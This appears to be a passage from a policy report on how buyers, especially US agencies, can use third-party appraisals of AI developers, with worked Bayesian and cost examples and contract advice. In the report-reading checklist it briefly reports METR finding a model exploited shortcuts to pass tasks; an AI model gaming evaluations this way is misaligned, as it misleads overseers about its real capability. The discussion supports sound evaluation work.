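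Congress has not made outside assessment of frontier developers compulsory, and the federal bills on the subject were still proposals in early December 2026. But the defence act passed in December 2025 gives one large buyer, the Pentagon, its own model assessment team under its chief AI officer. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), the department must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030. Because the deadline is 2028, a system bought in 2026 could be obsolete before anyone assesses it.

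OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal law that includes third-party audits and a "procurement gate", which would make government contracts depend on meeting the law's requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the obligations the blueprint lists are really a sequence, and that the most important parts have prerequisites OpenAI doesn't state. The shortage of CMMC assessors supports the general point that requirements like these depend on other things being in place first.

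### The same report, used in five ways

An appraisal can do quite different work depending on what an official attaches to it.

| Use | Example | Effect on the supplier | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry condition | CMMC's third-party assessments, before the pause | Can't win the contract without it | Suppliers cram, and good ones without a certificate are shut out |
| Scored factor | Software evaluations for Air Force and Army purchases in the 1990s | Gains or loses points | Points go to certificates that don't cover the product |
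| Presumption or evidence of compliance | Certification materials under the GSA clause | Has less to prove in other ways | Officials stop looking |
| Reduced liability | Proposed independent verification organisations | Faces fewer or smaller lawsuits | A weaker reason to prevent harm |
| Trigger for inspection | A scientific panel's alert to the European Commission | Has to open up to the regulator | Developers avoid asking questions with bad answers |

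Under EU law, a company that follows an official European standard gets a "presumption of compliance", meaning it counts as complying unless someone shows otherwise. The code of practice is weaker, because a company can rely on it to demonstrate compliance but gets no such presumption. GSA's clause is weaker still, because a certificate is only one of several documents a contractor can show.

Reducing the liability of certified developers needs the most caution. Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million a year in lawsuits, and a $5 million control would halve that. The control saves $10 million, so the developer buys it. If a certificate protects the developer from 60% of its liability, its expected loss falls to $8 million. The control would then save only $4 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer doesn't buy it. The public is worse off unless the assessor insists on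 that control or something as good. Legislators who offer this protection are therefore assuming that the assessor's checklist is better than the developer's own judgement about what might get it sued.

### What happens when more depends on the result

As more business comes to depend on a certificate, paper compliance becomes harder to deter. Let G be the business that depends on the certificate, F the cost of producing convincing paperwork with little behind it, q the chance of exposure and L the further loss if exposed. A weak supplier gains from the paperwork when

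(1 − q)G − qL > F

Suppose the paperwork costs $1 million and exposure would cost another $10 million. If the certificate brings in $5 million of business, the paperwork loses money on average once the chance of exposure is above about 27%. If it brings in $50 million, the chance has to be above about 82%. An assessor who is good enough for the smaller contract may therefore be far too weak for the larger one.

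G also grows when buyers copy each other. One agency may treat a certificate as a minor point in a supplier's favour, but if 30 agencies put the same line in their tenders, suppliers need the certificate to sell to the government at all. This can happen without anyone planning it. Something similar happened with CMMI Level 3, which programme offices kept requesting after the Defense Department had dropped it as a goal.

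Another drawback of an entry condition is that the whole reward depends on meeting one threshold. A supplier just below it will work hard to reach it, but a supplier well above it gains nothing by improving. For much the same reason, auditors in Gujarat under the old rules reported many readings just inside the legal pollution limit. A scored factor spreads the reward out so that even good suppliers gain from improving, but it leads to more argument about how the agency awarded each point.

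The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that it is still very hard to build AI evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This is a strong argument against making any current AI certificate a strict requirement for bidders. The concern applies much less to requiring bidders to submit reports they already have, because officials can discount a report's weak parts.

### Can purchasing do what regulation hasn't?

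One argument for procurement is that it can move faster than legislation. GSA's clause took effect three weeks after GSA issued it, because the agency adopted it as an exception to its existing regulation and left formal rulemaking for later. Congress, by comparison, has debated AI legislation for years. A buyer can also decline to buy from a developer without proving that the developer has done anything wrong.

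FedScoop's *Trump signs executive order curbing state regulation of AI* reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered officials to draft a proposal for Congress that would override state AI laws but exempt the states' own procurement and use of AI. This gives states a particular reason to require appraisals in their own contracts, which they could still do if their safety laws were overridden.

GSA also buys for many agencies at once. If it obtained one good appraisal of a developer and shared the findings, dozens of agencies would not each have to ask the same questions. M-25-22 already directs GSA to build a repository for sharing knowledge about AI purchases across the executive branch, and that would be an obvious place to keep the findings.

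But agencies have less leverage over developers than it seems. OpenAI sold ChatGPT to agencies for $1 each, so losing that payment would hardly matter to it. It would also lose future sales and some prestige, which may be worth a lot or very little. Contract terms also mostly cover the product being sold. GSA narrowed its clause during drafting to exclude a contractor's internal use of AI, but a developer's most dangerous activity may be testing models it hasn't released. An agency could ask for an appraisal of that testing too, but it would need enough bargaining power to get the developer to agree.

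### Does this favour the largest companies?

An appraisal has a large fixed cost, which companies with more sales can bear more easily. The CMMC quote that the five-person defence contractor described to Congress was almost $200,000. That is about 10% of a year's sales for a company with $2 million in revenue, and 0.002% for one with $10 billion. Some small suppliers will reasonably decide not to bid, leaving the government with fewer companies to choose from. This is contrary to the aim of M-25-22, in which OMB wants agencies to seek out newcomers and avoid depending on one supplier.

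Large companies may also help write the rules. The accord's six signatories, none of them smaller developers, have agreed to meet regularly to set standards. In August, Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported complaints from smaller developers about a government rulebook they couldn't read. The complaint is fair, because although keeping test questions secret makes them harder to game, keeping the criteria secret only helps those who were involved in writing them. The 1987 software method, despite its faults, gave every bidder the questions in advance.

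GSA's clause puts small integrators at a less obvious disadvantage to developers that sell directly to the government. A small integrator remains responsible for meeting the terms even when it has no control over the model, and it depends on the model's developer to tell it about incidents and changes. It has little power to make OpenAI or Google promise to do so.

Still, exempting small suppliers would be a mistake. A ten-person company's coding agent can do as much damage inside an agency's network as a large company's, and a small developer with a very capable model may have fewer people monitoring it. It makes more sense to set requirements by what the system can access and do than by the supplier's size. CMMC similarly ties its levels to the sensitivity of the information a contractor holds.

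An appraisal can also help a newcomer, as certification seems to have done for Indian software exporters outside the well-known clusters. An unknown supplier might need a certificate to get a meeting with a federal agency, even though OpenAI doesn't. Whether this benefit outweighs the fixed cost of an appraisal depends largely on who pays. An agency that wants small bidders could pay to have those on its shortlist appraised, or it could first run its own test on data the bidders haven't seen and ask only the likely winner for an appraisal.

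## How much should a favourable appraisal change a buyer's decision?

A buyer whose supplier has a certificate wants to know how likely the supplier is to still have a serious control failure, such as security alerts that nobody reads. The likelihood depends on how common such failures are, how often sound suppliers pass the appraisal, and how often unsound ones pass it.

### The risk after a pass and after a fail

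Bayes' rule combines these numbers. In words, take all the suppliers that pass and work out what fraction of them are unsound. In symbols, with U for an unsound supplier and S for a sound one:

P(U | pass) = P(pass | U) P(U) / [P(pass | U) P(U) + P(pass | S) P(S)]

The left side is the probability that a supplier is unsound, given that it passed.

The following figures are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones for AI appraisals. Suppose 20 out of 100 suppliers have a serious control failure, and an appraisal passes 12 of them (60%) along with 72 of the 80 sound suppliers (90%). Of the 84 suppliers that pass, 12 are unsound, so a pass lowers the buyer's estimate of the risk from 20% to about 14%. Eight of the 16 that fail the appraisal are unsound, so a fail raises the estimate to 50%.

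| Appraisal | Unsound suppliers that pass | All suppliers that pass | Risk after a pass | Risk after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60% | 84% | 14% | 50% |
| Gamed | 85% | 89% | 19% | 27% |
| Strict | 20% | 76% | 5% | 67% |

A pass in the gamed appraisal barely changes the buyer's estimate of the risk, which was 20% to begin with. A fail also becomes weaker evidence, because only unsound suppliers game the appraisal in this example. In the earlier example of coached interviews, sound suppliers also prepared and rarely failed, so a fail was stronger evidence against a supplier.

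A supplier that fails the strict appraisal still has a one in three chance of being sound, because sound suppliers are four times as common as unsound ones and one in ten sound suppliers fails. A buyer should therefore find out why a supplier failed before ruling it out.

A buyer cannot reliably detect a gamed appraisal from the assessor's overall pass rate. The ordinary appraisal passes 84% of suppliers and the gamed one 89%, and a buyer could easily attribute the difference to better applicants. Buyers need repeat checks or records of later incidents to tell the two appraisals apart.

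The starting risk matters at least as much as the appraisal. If 10% of suppliers are unsound, an ordinary pass lowers the risk to 7%; if 40% are, it lowers the risk to 31%, and a buyer may not know which starting risk is right. The outcome studies of software suppliers don't establish the starting risk for AI developers, so it makes sense to try several values and see whether the decision changes.

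### Buyers mostly see passes

A supplier that fails can try again or go to another assessor, then show buyers only the pass. Suppose the supplier fixes nothing, assessors become no more lenient, and each makes mistakes independently. With two attempts at the ordinary appraisal, 84% of unsound suppliers and 99% of sound ones get at least one pass. The risk that a supplier with a pass is unsound is then 17.5% instead of 14%. With four attempts it rises to 19.6%, and the pass is nearly useless to the buyer.

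*Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) describes a theoretical result that the credit ratings buyers see are biased when sellers shop around and disclose selectively, even if every agency is unbiased. A pass on the second attempt is still good news if the supplier fixed the problem in between, so the buyer has to ask what changed.

Summary statistics can have the same problem. ISACA reports that organisations achieved 86% of the improvement objectives they recorded in CMMI appraisals from 2019 to 2023. The organisations set those objectives themselves. The figure also covers only approved appraisals, so it can't show how organisations that gave up along the way fared.

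Certifiers also withhold detail, sometimes for a good reason. *Coarse Grades* shows that a simple pass or fail can give the public more information than exact scores would. Mediocre suppliers are more willing to seek a certificate that groups them with better ones, and the information gained when they take part can outweigh the detail lost. But a buyer choosing between two suppliers that passed still needs the detail, and can ask each for it in confidence.

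### When silence is bad news

In theory, buyers shouldn't need to see the failures. Suppose five suppliers sell products worth 100, 80, 60, 40 and 20 to buyers, and each has a free, reliable report proving its product's value. If all five stay silent, buyers pay the average, 60. The best supplier therefore shows its report and gets 100. The other four now average 50, so the next best shows its report too, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Economists call this "unraveling". Dranove and Jin trace the result to 1981 papers by Grossman and Milgrom.

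They list eight assumptions behind it, and AI suppliers fit several of them badly. Quality must run along a single scale, and buyers must all value it in the same way and pay something for any improvement. But a developer may be good at protecting customers' data and bad at containing its agents, and a hospital and an advertising agency will care about different things. Suppliers must know their own quality, which Anthropic did not while its test environments were open to the internet. They must also have no strategic reason to withhold that information, such as avoiding a price war. Buyers must know the range of quality on the market and draw the right conclusion when a supplier discloses nothing, and disclosure must be free.

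Suppose instead that disclosure costs each of the five suppliers 15 in fees and staff time. If buyers assume that a silent supplier is the worst one, they pay it 20. The supplier worth 40 then discloses, because it keeps 25. But if buyers expect both of the bottom two to stay silent, they pay 30, and the supplier worth 40 stays silent. Either belief is correct if buyers hold it. If disclosure costs 25, the supplier worth 40 would keep only 15 by disclosing, which is less than the 20 it would get even if buyers assumed it was the worst, so it stays silent whatever they believe.

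*Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full unraveling is possible only if the cost of disclosure never exceeds what a supplier gains by not being taken for the worst supplier. Even then, there may be other outcomes in which some better suppliers stay silent.

Silence is also too common among AI suppliers to reveal much. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found no information on third-party testing for 23 of the 30 agents it covered. Suppose six of the 30 have a serious control failure. Even if all six are among the 23 without testing information, the risk for an agent in that group is only 26% (6 out of 23), compared with 20% for all 30.

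Buyers tend to be too trusting when a supplier withholds information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2021) ran an experiment in which some players could reveal or withhold information and others had to guess what it was. The first group mostly revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many in the second group weren't suspicious enough of missing information unless they got repeated feedback. A company that picks an AI supplier once every few years gets very little such feedback.

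A supplier that stays silent about an existing report is much more suspicious than one that has no report. The supplier has already paid for the work, and a confidentiality agreement can protect most of its secrets. A buyer can ask for a written list of every outside appraisal in the past three years, including any that ended early or went badly.

Pushing too hard for disclosure can backfire, though. Dranove and Jin cite research showing that sellers who must disclose everything may choose to find out less, as when a drug company runs fewer studies of side effects. A buyer that rejects every supplier with a past failure could discourage suppliers from looking for failures in the same way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes a similar trade-off for reviews inside AI companies. Developers may be more willing to host a review if nothing becomes public, but outsiders then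 can't judge its scope, quality or conclusions.

### Several certificates from the same documents

A supplier with three certificates would be safer than a supplier with one if the appraisals were independent. Bayes' rule is easier to apply repeatedly using odds. A 20% risk means odds of 1 to 4 that the supplier is unsound. Each ordinary pass multiplies those odds by 0.6/0.9, or two-thirds. One pass gives odds of 1 to 6 (14%), two give 1 to 9 (10%), and three reduce the risk to about 7%.

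But a second assessor may read the same policies, interview the same managers and accept the same selection of records. Whatever fooled the first assessor will then probably fool the second. For two passes, A and B, the correct formula is

odds after both = prior odds × P(A | U)/P(A | S) × P(B | U, A)/P(B | S, A)

The last fraction covers only suppliers that passed the first appraisal. If 90% of the unsound ones and 95% of the sound ones also pass the second, the second certificate lowers the risk that a supplier is unsound from 14.3% to 13.6%. An independent certificate would have lowered it to 10%.

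The AI Safety Index and SaferAI's ratings draw on mostly the same public documents, so a favourable result from one adds little to a favourable result from the other. Certificates can also cover different failures. A clean SOC 2 report and a certificate for resisting hostile prompts may both be valuable, but neither makes the other more believable. Before counting a second certificate as further evidence, a buyer should ask what its assessor examined that the first assessor didn't.

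### Reading the report

EU financial regulation offers a good model for using such documents. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (European Commission, 2024) applies when banks, insurers and other financial companies buy technology services for critical or important functions. Over time, these companies may not rely solely on certificates or on audit reports that the supplier provides. To use these documents at all, they must check that the scope covers the systems and controls they consider important, that the documents aren't obsolete, that the assessor is competent, and that the assessor tested whether key controls operate effectively.

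Suppose a power company is considering an AI agent that reroutes electricity after a fault, and the supplier sends an appraisal report. The company's staff could read it in this order:

1. Legal entity and product. The name in the report should match the name in the contract, and the product should be the agent on offer. If the report covers the supplier's billing software, the staff can stop here.
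2. Period. A report on January to June leaves five months uncovered by the start of December. A letter from management about the gap is only the supplier's own word.
3. Criteria. The staff need the actual thresholds as well as the name of the standard. For tests of a model, they also need to know what counted as success. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives the example of METR's tests of GPT-5.4. At first, the model seemed able to complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about six hours once METR excluded successes in which the model had exploited a shortcut.
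4. Access. The staff should check that the assessor drew its own sample from complete logs. Effort matters too. OpenAI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute improved models' performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59% by letting them process ten times as much text. A short test can therefore make a model look less dangerous than it is.
5. Exceptions. The staff should judge each failed test for themselves. If the emergency stop failed in one test out of 40, the assessor might reasonably call it minor, but a power company shouldn't.
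6. Exclusions. The staff should list everything the report leaves to others, such as the cloud host's controls, and decide who will check each item.
7. The assessor's ties. The staff should find out who chose and paid the assessor, what other business it has with the supplier, and who had the last word on the text. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes an arrangement in which the developer gets a limited time to correct errors and request redactions, while the evaluator keeps editorial control.
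8. Changes since. The staff should compare the model, tools and safeguards in the report with those on sale now.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI did not disclose how they number and track versions of their models, so customers may struggle to tell which version they are using. Policy changes can be just as hard to trace. Zhu found that Anthropic lists the changes across four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework but has withdrawn the three earlier texts, so readers can't check the list unless they kept copies.

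### What to ask for besides the report

Some of the best evidence comes from the buyer's own checks and the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) warns US healthcare organisations against relying solely on standard questionnaires and security certificates. It recommends asking suppliers for their incident history, including past model failures and recalls, and contacting their existing customers.

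As with breaches, the number of incidents is a poor guide. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* lists known incidents or reported security concerns for eight of its 30 agents, including products from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. A buyer will learn more by asking how the supplier discovered each incident, how long the fix took and what the supplier changed afterwards.

The buyer should also test the product in its own setting. The power company could let the agent recommend actions for three months without carrying them out, then compare its recommendations with what the engineers did. It could also run the agent on data from past storms, in case the three months are quiet. These tests would reveal problems that a general test might miss, such as confusion over the company's own names for its equipment, but they wouldn't show whether the supplier's staff read their security alerts.

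The buyer needs audit rights to check that. Suppose the power company's own engineers sample the supplier's logs, with a 70% chance of finding a serious control failure if there is one and a 5% chance of a false alarm if there isn't. If the supplier has already passed an ordinary appraisal, a clean result from the engineers lowers the risk of such a failure from 14% to about 5%, as low as it would be after a pass on a strict appraisal alone. This assumes that the engineers choose their own sample and aren't prone to miss the same problems as the first assessor.

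Few customers can persuade a large developer to let them audit it. The EU financial rules allow "pooled audits", in which several customers of the same supplier share one audit. They also require the contract to let the customer ask the supplier to extend future certificates or reports to other relevant systems. Such an extension is cheaper than a separate audit and benefits other customers too.

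The Health Sector Coordinating Council suggests that buyers get 30 days' notice of non-critical updates, 72 hours' notice of security patches, and the right to delay or reject updates and go back to an earlier version. If the model runs on the supplier's servers, the right to reject an update is useless once the supplier has switched off the old version, so the contract should specify how long that version will stay available. Waiting 72 hours for an urgent patch could do harm, so some buyers will prefer to get the patch at once and the explanation the same day.

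Termination rights need specific triggers, such as the supplier losing a certificate, hiding an incident or replacing the model without notice. The buyer also needs a practical way to leave, because a buyer that can't manage without the supplier for a week will probably never use its right to terminate. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that suppliers give at least 12 to 18 months' warning before discontinuing a product, and help customers move to a replacement. The EU rules require a documented exit plan that the customer reviews and tests.

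### A meeting scheduler and a power grid

Doing all this for every purchase would be excessive. The Health Sector Coordinating Council sorts AI systems into four tiers by how much harm a failure could cause, with meeting schedulers in the lowest tier and systems that control critical infrastructure in the highest.

Suppose a meeting scheduler saves an office $30,000 a year, and a serious control failure at its supplier would cost the office $20,000. Even if the supplier fails a strict appraisal, which puts the risk at 67%, the expected loss is only about $13,000. No appraisal result would make the scheduler a bad purchase, though a buyer could use one to choose between two similar products. That conclusion changes if the scheduler can read everyone's email, because the possible loss is then much larger than the task suggests.

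Now suppose the power company's agent would save $5 million a year, and a serious control failure at its supplier would cause $50 million of harm on average, including harm to the public. The agent is worth buying only if the risk of such a failure is below 10%. Without an appraisal, the expected loss is $10 million. An ordinary pass lowers it to $7.1 million and a gamed one to $9.6 million, both still more than the agent would save. A strict pass lowers it to $2.6 million, which is less than the saving. Some failures would cause much more harm than the average, so a company responsible for hospitals' electricity may reasonably insist on a risk much lower than 10%.

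| | Meeting scheduler | Agent that reroutes electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a pass | Decides between similar products | Necessary, but not enough without other checks |
| Reading the report | Entity, product and dates | All eight steps, with the full test results |
| Buyer's own tests | A short trial | Months of recommendations without control, plus past storms |
| Notice of changes | Ordinary release notes | 30 days, with the old version kept available |
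| Audit | None | The buyer's own or a pooled audit |
| Leaving | Cancel the subscription | A rehearsed return to manual control |

If the power company can get only an ordinary pass, it can reduce the possible harm instead of the chance of failure. Suppose an engineer has to approve every action, which lowers the saving to $4 million and the harm from a failure to $20 million. The expected loss after an ordinary pass is then $2.9 million, so the agent is worth buying. This calculation assumes that the engineers read what they approve, and somebody has to check that they do.
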